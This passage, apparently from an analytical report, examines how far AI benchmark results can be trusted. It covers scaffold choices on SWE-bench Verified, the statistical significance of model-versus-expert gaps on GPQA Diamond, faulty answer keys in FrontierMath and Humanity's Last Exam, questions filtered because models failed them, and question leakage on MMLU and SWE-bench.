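| GPT-5 | 477 | Extra prompt about checking solutions | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 500 | All problems restored | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Not given | Google's own runs | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not given | Single attempt | 76.2% |

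For Claude 4, Anthropic dropped the planning tool and moved to the full set of problems. It also published "high compute" scores, for which the model made several attempts at each problem. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the tests the model could see, and a scoring model chose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score by about seven points and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. As with o1's 93% on the AIME, the extra points came from selecting among the model's attempts.

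When OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5, it left out 23 problems that didn't run reliably on its computers. For GPT-5.1's release, it used all 500 problems and rescored GPT-5 at 72.8%, down from 74.9%. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved about 357 of the original 477 problems but only about seven of the 23 restored ones. The GPT-5.1 release post, which scores both models the same way, shows a gain of 3.5 points over GPT-5, but the gain looks like only 1.4 points if GPT-5's score is taken from its own release post.

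Leaving out problems sometimes matters less than this. Epoch AI omits 16 problems and calculated that omitting them would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The short prompt OpenAI gave GPT-5, which told it to check its solutions thoroughly, is a smaller concern. OpenAI also tried the prompt on o3 and noted that it didn't help.

Google disclosed less about the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its May 2025 table lists a score of 63.2% and separates single from multiple attempts on several benchmarks, but not on this one. Google's later table for the Gemini 3 Pro release, reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, is labelled "single attempt" and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.6%. The score may have fallen because Google switched from multiple attempts to one, because it used a different scaffold, or because the May score was for a preview version. Google's tables don't give enough detail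 to tell.

These changes make it unsafe to infer a trend from scores in different release posts, though they weren't necessarily attempts to flatter a new model. Using all 500 problems is better practice than using 477, and OpenAI's restated score for GPT-5 made its older model look worse than before. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

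### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same scaffold. Those in favour want any difference in scores to come from the models. The SWE-bench team runs a separate "bash only" ranking for this purpose, alongside an open leaderboard for complete systems of any design. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also uses a uniform setup, on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A shared scaffold also lets other people repeat the test and stops a developer from adjusting the scaffold to the benchmark to raise its score.

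The case against a shared scaffold is that it is rarely neutral. It may suit one developer's models and work poorly with another's, as DeepSeek R1's 33% suggests. It may also be too weak for all of them. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. The earlier scores came from the same setup for every model but understated what the models could do.

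Strong models now seem to depend less on an elaborate scaffold. Every model in the September ranking of Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) uses the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.00%, and models from five other developers score above 93%, although contamination may partly explain these high scores.

A shared scaffold is usually the better way to test whether one model is better than another. When models are compared with human experts, there is more reason to let each model use the tools it was built for, since a programmer would expect to work in a familiar editor. However, the developer shouldn't tune those tools on the benchmark's problems unless the experts can practise on those problems too.

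Developers sometimes use both a benchmark's default scaffold and their own in one document. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), the Terminal-Bench results all use that benchmark's default scaffold, while the Gemini scores on SWE-Bench Pro come from an internal Google scaffold. Epoch AI's hub now includes results from its own simple scaffold and from commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a model has scores from both, readers can see how much its performance depends on the software around it.

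## Whether a gap between model and experts is larger than chance

o1's lead over OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond, 77.3% to 69.7%, comes to 15 of the 198 questions. With another set of 198 questions, or another group of PhDs, the lead would have been larger or smaller. Before treating it as evidence that o1 was better, a reader needs to know how much it could vary by chance. OpenAI published no such estimate in its post, and few others do. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* (2025) came with any statistical testing.

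### The standard error of a score and of a gap

The usual method comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applies textbook statistics to tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions that nobody has written. A model has some true accuracy on the larger set, and its score on the sample is an estimate of it. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

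√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For o1 this is √(0.773 × 0.227 ÷ 198), or 2.98 percentage points. For the experts it is √(0.697 × 0.303 ÷ 198), or 3.27 points.

The two standard errors combine to give the gap a standard error of √(2.98² + 3.27²) = 4.42 points. The 7.6-point lead is about 1.7 times its standard error, and this ratio is called z. If o1 and the experts were equally accurate in the long run, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time (a p-value of 0.09). Most researchers call a result statistically significant only if this probability is below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for o1's lead is 7.6 ± 1.96 × 4.42, or about −1 to +16 points.

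The best single estimate of o1's lead over the experts is still 7.6 points, and nearly all of the interval is above zero, so this result doesn't show that they were equal. Even if o1's true lead was 7.6 points, a comparison this small would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the two scores are independent, that the model and the experts each answered every question once, and that two answers from the same expert are no more alike than answers from two different experts. One answer per question is a guess for the experts, but it is consistent with their score of 69.7%, which is 138 correct answers out of 198. It is wrong for o1, whose score must be an average over several runs, because 69.2% in biology is about 13.1 of the 19 questions and a single run would give a whole number.

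Published error bars can also mislead. A Substack post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that when developers' charts have error bars at all, the bars nearly always extend one standard error each way. Epoch AI's main chart uses the same convention. On such a chart, o1's bar would run from 74.3% to 80.3% and the experts' bar from 66.4% to 73.0%. Because the bars don't overlap, many readers would conclude that the gap was statistically significant, although z is only 1.7. The 95% intervals do overlap, but checking them for overlap isn't reliable either, because two such intervals can overlap slightly when the gap is significant. Calculating the standard error of the gap itself is safer.

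On small tests the formula also gives error bars that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable on small samples. For o1's 198 questions, the Wilson interval is 70.9% to 82.6%, only about half a percentage point lower at each end than the formula's.

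The correction matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 of its attempts at Mercor's accounting tasks, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for that result. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, which is still too narrow because the 20 attempts covered only four tasks.

### When both sides answer the same questions

o1 and the experts answered the same test, so their scores probably aren't independent. If a question set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them changes less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the two sides question by question.

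The gap depends only on the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. If the two sides are equally good, each should win about half of these, as with coin tosses. z is roughly the difference between the two win counts divided by the square root of their sum.

OpenAI published only totals, so nobody outside the company can do this for o1. The table gives two invented results that would both produce 153 correct answers for o1 and 138 for the experts:

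| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 107 | 125 |
| Only o1 right | 46 | 28 |
| Only the experts right | 31 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 32 |
| z | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| p-value | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The same 15-question lead is significant in the second column but not in the first. A lead of that size is significant at the 5% level if the model and the experts disagree on fewer than 59 questions.

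Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing their scores by question makes a comparison between two models much more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance (the square of the standard error) was typically about half of what it would be for independent scores.

The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people. The US standards agency NIST analysed 22 models' results on GPQA Diamond, and its *New Report* describes only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for the models. NIST acknowledges that this may just be because the writers' ratings were poor.

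More direct evidence comes from *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when people had read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image. Pairing would probably still have helped o1's case, but perhaps by less than the second column suggests.

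### Fixed questions and repeated runs

The choice of questions is a source of chance only if the claim extends beyond the questions tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of the same kind. Some pairs of models on GPQA Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

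If the claim is only about the 198 Diamond questions, a model's score varies by chance only between runs, and averaging over many runs removes nearly all of that variation. If OpenAI averaged o1's score over 64 attempts per question, the number it used for majority voting, the remaining standard error is below 0.4 points. The experts' score would still be uncertain, because other PhDs would have given different answers.

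OpenAI's phrase "human PhD-level accuracy" suggests accuracy on questions of this kind in general, not just on these 198. Repeated runs help less in estimating this generalized accuracy. Epoch AI's average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 16 runs was 55%, with a margin of ±3 points. If the 3 is a standard error, as in Epoch AI's charts, the 16 runs reduced it only slightly from the 3.5 points that the formula gives for one run, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions.

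Miller gives a more favourable example in which two-thirds of the variance in a score comes from differences between runs. If that were true of o1, averaging would cut its standard error from 3.0 to 1.7 points, and z for its lead over the experts would rise from 1.7 to about 2.1, just past the usual threshold for significance. Whether o1's lead is significant therefore depends on how much of the variance in its score comes from differences between runs, which OpenAI didn't publish.

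Miller also calculates how large a gap between two models must be for a paired test with 198 questions to detect it 80% of the time. The gap must be 13.2 points with one run of each model, or 7.5 points with ten runs of each. Human experts can't repeat the test in the same way because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. If only the model repeats the test, Miller's formula gives 10.8 points, which is well above o1's lead.

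Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more consistent, because this changes the model being tested and can increase the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance of answering another correctly. At temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its score depends more on which questions the test includes.

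Many runs of one model are also not equivalent to a group of test-takers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model rated the same sentences. In one condition, people's ratings varied, but the model gave the maximum rating every time, even with its temperature set to 1.0. Running o1 64 times gives a more precise estimate of that one system's accuracy, but testing 64 PhDs would also show how much PhDs differ from one another, which is usually the larger unknown on the human side.

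### A few experts who answer many questions

Suppose five experts each answer all 198 Diamond questions and get 110, 126, 139, 150 and 165 right. Their average is 138, or 69.7%. Together they have given 990 answers, and an analyst who put n = 990 into the formula would get a standard error of 1.5 points. o1's lead would then have a z of 2.3 and look significant.

But the 990 answers come from only five people, and one unusually strong or weak expert can move the average by several points. The analyst should start from the five experts' scores instead. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is 10.7 points. Dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 4.8 points, more than three times the first figure.

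Even if we treat the questions as fixed and o1's score as exact, its lead is now only 1.6 standard errors. Because five scores give a poor estimate of how much experts vary, a gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, rather than 1.96. The p-value is 0.19, and the 95% interval for the experts' true average runs from 56% to 83%. Doubling the number of experts would bring the standard error down to about 3.4 points, but doubling the questions would barely reduce it.

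In practice each expert often answers only part of a test, since a chemist may be no use on the physics questions. If each question gets one answer, the standard error of the experts' score is

√(b² ÷ k + (p × (1 − p) − b²) ÷ n)

where k is the number of experts and b is the standard deviation of their true accuracies. The table uses 10 points for b, close to the spread in the example above, and a standard error of 3.0 points for o1:

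| Experts | Questions each | Standard error of experts' score | Standard error of gap | z for a 7.6-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 22 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 198 | 1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The simple calculation for o1 matches the last row, so it is correct only if every question went to a different expert or all the experts were equally good. Neither seems likely. The spread among OpenAI's PhDs is unknown, but 10 points is not an extreme assumption, given that Mercor's accountants scored anywhere from 0% to about 90%.

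The same thing happens when questions come in groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Grouping multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. The same formula applies to answers grouped by expert.

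Adding experts also has limits, because people with the same training may make the same mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the outcomes of A/B tests, which try two versions of something, such as a web page, on real users. Their answers to the same item had a correlation of 0.54, so they provided about as much information as 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.54), or 1.8, independent experts. Despite this agreement, only 48.5% of their predictions were right, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 items right. Extra items would have been more informative than another 15 experts with the same beliefs, who would have added almost nothing.

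Allowing for differences between participants can change a study's conclusions. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models predict individual people's beliefs and how those beliefs change, recalculated its results 1,000 times, each time drawing a new sample from its 54 participants. For predicting changes, the models' intervals reached no higher than 72.7, while the human interval began at 80.9. For predicting the beliefs themselves, the human and model intervals overlapped, and the paper does not claim a difference.

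### How many experts and questions a study needs

Detecting a 7.6-point lead 80% of the time takes about 525 questions, more than the 448 in the full GPQA set, if the scores are near o1's and the experts' and all answers are independent. Pairing and repeated runs reduce the number of questions needed, but halving the gap quadruples it. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, even with pairing and no variation between runs.

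The number of experts needed depends on how much their scores vary. With a spread of 10.7 points, as among the five invented experts, a study would need about 18 experts answering every question to have the same 80% chance, even with the questions treated as fixed. A claim about experts and questions in general needs enough of both, because adding experts can't make up for a small or unusual set of questions.

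Medical researchers have long faced this problem in studies where several radiologists read the same scans. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, which had 17 radiologists read 500 cases, cites a recommendation to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. In the table above, going from three experts to nine reduces the standard error of the experts' score by two points.

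A suitable analysis also needs each person's answers. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares how people and models judge time, uses a statistical model that accounts for grouping in two ways, with one term for the person or AI system giving each judgement and another for the template behind each item.

Many publications leave out the information this analysis needs. Of the 101 reports on image-question benchmarks that Kang and colleagues checked, 51.5% had no human score, and another 27.7% gave one without the number of participants. Even in radiology, none of the lung nodule detection studies reviewed in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reported results for each reader and case. According to the review, its own confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

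### Why large leads are different

Chance matters most when a model has only just passed the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%, 2.8 points above the 81.2% of GPQA's validators, but the standard error of that gap is about 3.3 points, even if the validators' 396 answers count as independent. The date on which a model first passed 81.2% is therefore weak evidence of when models became more accurate than the validators.

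Chance no longer plausibly explains the lead that the strongest models of late 2026 have over experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which is 26.6 points above OpenAI's PhDs, or 7.5 standard errors by the simple calculation. If that human score had come from five people who varied as much as those in the example, the lead would still be more than five standard errors. Under the same assumption, GPT-6 Astra's 15-point lead over the validators would be about three standard errors, which is enough for significance even with five people.

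A standard error estimates only how much a result would vary if new questions or new people were drawn in the same way, so it doesn't detect a fault that affects every draw. In *HUME* (2025), which compares people and models on text-analysis tasks, the best model scored 75.4 on classifying emotions and people scored 45.8, with a 95% interval of 32.6 to 59.7. The gap is far too large to be chance. But people's labels agreed poorly with one another, and the paper suggests that the model may have learned quirks in the labelling instead of understanding emotions better.

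GPT-6 Astra's lead over OpenAI's PhDs could have a similar weakness. If those PhDs were rushed or answered questions outside their field, a thousand more PhDs tested in the same way would also score too low. The larger sample would shrink the standard error and make the lead look more certain.

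## Wrong answer keys, selected questions and leaked questions

Three common faults in test questions distort the gap between models and experts in different ways. Wrong answer keys usually make the stronger side's lead look smaller. Choosing questions because models failed them lowers those models' scores but affects people's much less. Leaked questions raise a model's score without changing the experts' score.

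### How a wrong key affects each side

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 100 questions with four options each, and five of the keys are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95%, because five of its answers are marked wrong. An expert who is right 70% of the time scores about 67%, with 66.5 points from the 95 questions with correct keys and about half a point from mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. The model's true lead of 30 points shrinks to 28.

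A score above 95% on this test therefore needs explaining. If five keys are wrong, a model that scores 98% must have received credit for at least three wrong answers. It may have made the same mistake as the question writer, or the answer key may have been in its training data. It is also possible that fewer than five keys are wrong.

### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, had far more errors than Epoch AI expected. After mathematicians reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it would complete a human review before publishing new scores.

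The final count was higher still, at 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrects 135 problems and removes 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Earlier reviewers probably missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, the hardest take days, and few reviewers can spend that long on someone else's problem.

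The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three errors that Epoch AI had fixed in January:

- The grading software was at fault on one problem. After fixing it, Epoch AI gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings.
- Another problem was stated wrongly. Epoch AI corrected the text and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on this part of the benchmark. Only two solved it.
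- A third problem, one of the few that are public, also had an error in its text. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, which was not the problem its author had in mind.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose in the June revision and the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. If every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version.

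The revision also casts doubt on the result of the March 2025 human competition, in which o4-mini solved five of 23 questions and the average team solved 4.4. If those questions had errors at the same rate as the whole benchmark, about ten of them were faulty. The gap was 0.6 questions, so one corrected answer key could change which side was ahead. Epoch AI's list of changes doesn't include rescoring the competition.

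Epoch AI could rescore the teams' 2025 answers where the key was wrong, but this wouldn't help where the question itself was wrong, because the teams had spent their time on a different problem from the corrected one. Comparing Fable 5's 87% with the average team's 19% would also be a mistake, because the two scores come from different questions and different versions of the key.

### Doubtful answers in GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

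Estimated error rates are much lower for GPQA Diamond. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. Another LabIndex page gives a range of 5% to 10% and puts the highest score a model could properly reach at about 95%.

Some models have scored higher than that. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 of the 198 questions, which means it missed about seven. If 8% of the questions (about 16) are invalid, it must have matched the key on at least nine of them. Random guessing would match about four on average, and nine or more less than 1% of the time.

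The most likely explanation is that many of the "invalid" questions are flawed but still answerable. A question can leave out a necessary assumption and still have one option that most specialists would choose. Contamination is also possible, because the questions have circulated since 2023. Either way, a model that scores 96% rather than 94% may be better at guessing what question writers meant, and the difference is weak evidence that it is better at science.

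Wrong keys in GPQA Diamond also lower the models' scores more than the validators' scores. The dataset includes only questions on which the validators mostly agreed with the key, so if a question has a wrong key, at least one validator probably chose the same wrong answer and received credit for it.

The worst known errors in Humanity's Last Exam are in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed them while testing its own agent. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports FutureHouse's finding that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only questions in these subjects.

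One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, of which only five atoms have ever been made. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, may not be chemically noble, and doesn't appear in published lists of the noble gases found on Earth. Another question asks how long a single-dose glass ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as allowing one hour only for vials, so the contents of an ampoule should be used immediately.

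The exam's makers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's method, raised the figure to 25%. That is almost within FutureHouse's margin of error, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much doubt makes an answer wrong.

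FutureHouse had some interest in finding errors in the exam, because they make its agent's score look better. But the exam's makers had the opposite interest, and the 18% error rate they found is still high. A specialist who answered every question in this part of the exam correctly would score about 82% if the makers' figure is right and about 71% if FutureHouse's is.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

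The makers of Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met these criteria. Human reviewers narrowed these down to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

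This procedure can give equally good models very different scores. Suppose two models can each answer 500 of 1,000 questions, with 250 in common. If the benchmark's makers remove every question the first model can answer, it scores 0% on the remaining 500, and the second model scores 50%.

An expert's score on the remaining questions depends on how closely the difficulty of questions for experts matches their difficulty for the first model. If the two are unrelated, an expert who could answer 70% of the original questions will still answer about 70% of those that remain. If the model mostly fails questions that experts also find hard, the expert's score will fall too, though not to zero. The few studies that have compared the two suggest that they are only weakly related.

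The low scores at the exam's release were therefore partly a result of how it was made, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They scored above zero partly because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. The paper also warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The filter also exaggerates the improvement from one generation of models to the next. The paper lists GPT-5, which came out later, at 25.3%. Its lead over the earlier models is partly real and partly a result of the filter, because the makers removed questions that models of the earlier generation could answer but removed none because of GPT-5.

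Removing the questions that models answer correctly can also increase the share of wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong keys. The models answer 760 of the 950 correctly keyed questions correctly, so the makers reject those and keep the other 190. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 wrongly keyed questions stay in as well. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% before anyone has reviewed the questions.

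The exam's actual rejection rate was similar, about four in five attempts, although some attempts may have been revisions of the same question. Reviewers can remove faulty questions afterwards, but the exam's makers excused them from fully checking long solutions. The filter is therefore a plausible reason for the high error rate in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive to defeat models, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused their own writers.

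EuroExec's questions and Mercor's accounting tasks have the same bias in a milder form, because they were written to be hard for AI models. ARC-AGI's makers instead removed puzzles that too few people could solve, which raises the human score.

### Leaked questions and an audit of MMLU

Contamination can be accidental. Developers train models on vast collections of web pages, which may include a benchmark's own files, a blog post that discusses its questions, or the practice exam the questions came from. MMLU is especially exposed because students collected its questions from free online sources.

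Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure how much leaked questions matter. They took 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and searched the web for the opening of each question. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and also the exact text of the correct answer. By this definition, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

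The 13.8% figure measures what is on the web, which may differ from what was in any model's training data. It probably underestimates exposure, because the search looked only at short extracts from five results. The figures for single subjects are very rough. In philosophy, for example, the reported 66.7% is six questions out of nine.

The audit also estimates that contamination adds about four points to accuracy. This figure was calculated by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not measured.

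A separate experiment tested whether models depend on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways, once as a plain paraphrase and once with the main subject described indirectly instead of named. Six models then answered all three versions:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
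| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when questions were worded indirectly and 5.1 points when they were paraphrased. We would expect this if the models had memorized some of the questions, but there are other explanations. A question that describes a person or law without naming it requires an extra step, so people might do worse on it too. The audit didn't test any people. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes when it rewrote the questions.

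Some of the numbers are also hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorization, but a simpler explanation is that their software failed to read many of the model's answers. The audit's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, but this should match the 7.0 because both cover the same models and questions. All six models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

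To test for memorization, Reddy M and Karmakar hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked the model to restore it. Their highest figure is that 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorization. But a model can guess a missing word without having seen the question, just as anyone who knows some biology could complete "plants make sugar from sunlight by ...". Restoring a wrong option word for word is better evidence, and the models did this 14.2% of the time on average.

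The audit is good evidence that many MMLU questions are easy to find online with their answers, but weaker evidence of how many points this adds to a score. Even a small effect would matter for the closest comparisons. When Google announced that Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts on MMLU, the model led by about 28 questions. If 13.8% of the whole test had leaked, that would be about 1,940 questions. The lead would disappear if Gemini Ultra had answered one in 70 of those correctly only because it had seen them before.

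### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

It selected the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests require a new function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never give that name, so a programmer who fixes the bug but names the function something else fails. Other tests check for features that are missing from the description.

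These 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 97% in Vals AI's ranking, which would mean it solved at least 67 of the 82. Some of these were probably difficult but not impossible, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the style of the surrounding code. A model could also solve them by remembering the original fix.

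OpenAI found direct evidence that models have memorized some of the fixes. The problems come from public software projects, so the human solutions are online. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and correctly named the later version of the software that introduced it.

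OpenAI then tested what three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

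This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't publish an estimate of how many points the exposure added. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its benchmarking hub, although it had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 249. Some of the faults help the model, because the tests check too little to reject an incomplete fix. This was the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks.

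### Results on new and private questions

Against these doubts, there is strong evidence that models have also improved greatly on questions they can't have seen. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the model faced that year's new problems and still finished in the middle of the human contestants. In Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, AI systems did better on the newest cases, most of which had appeared after the models' training data ended.

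All but twelve of FrontierMath's problems are private. In 2025, o4-mini scored 19% on the old version, so it solved at most about a third of the problems without errors. Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected set. Errors in the old version therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

OpenAI has access to some of the FrontierMath problems, but this doesn't seem to have helped its models much. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems, the hidden ones may have been easier, which could mask a small advantage on the others.

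Open research problems are an even better safeguard because they have no solution to leak. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by late October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Every solution came after the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested, so none of those models could have learned one in training. A computer can also check a formal proof step by step, which removes the need for an answer key.

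Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the overall progress of reasoning models, though it may still explain a narrow lead on an old public test. New questions don't solve the other problems as easily. A private benchmark can have just as many wrong keys, and outsiders are less likely to find them. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, whereas FrontierMath's errors went largely uncorrected until its owner reviewed the whole set. New questions also rarely come with an expert baseline, and for unsolved problems the only human score at the start is zero.

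## What developer-reported scores are worth as evidence

When a company announces a model, most of the scores in the announcement are its own. Such scores can be accurate and still fall short of independent evidence, for four reasons:

- The company chooses which benchmarks, settings and runs to publish.
- It may have access to the benchmark's questions and answers.
- It may recruit the human experts it compares the model with.
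- Later articles repeat its number, so ten citations can come from a single measurement.

None of these shows that a particular score is wrong. Outside testers have rerun the same models on a few benchmarks, which gives some idea of how large the errors are.

### Epoch AI's check of eight GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested. It treated its own average score as the model's true accuracy and checked whether the developer's figure differed from that average by more than chance would explain.

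| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
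| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

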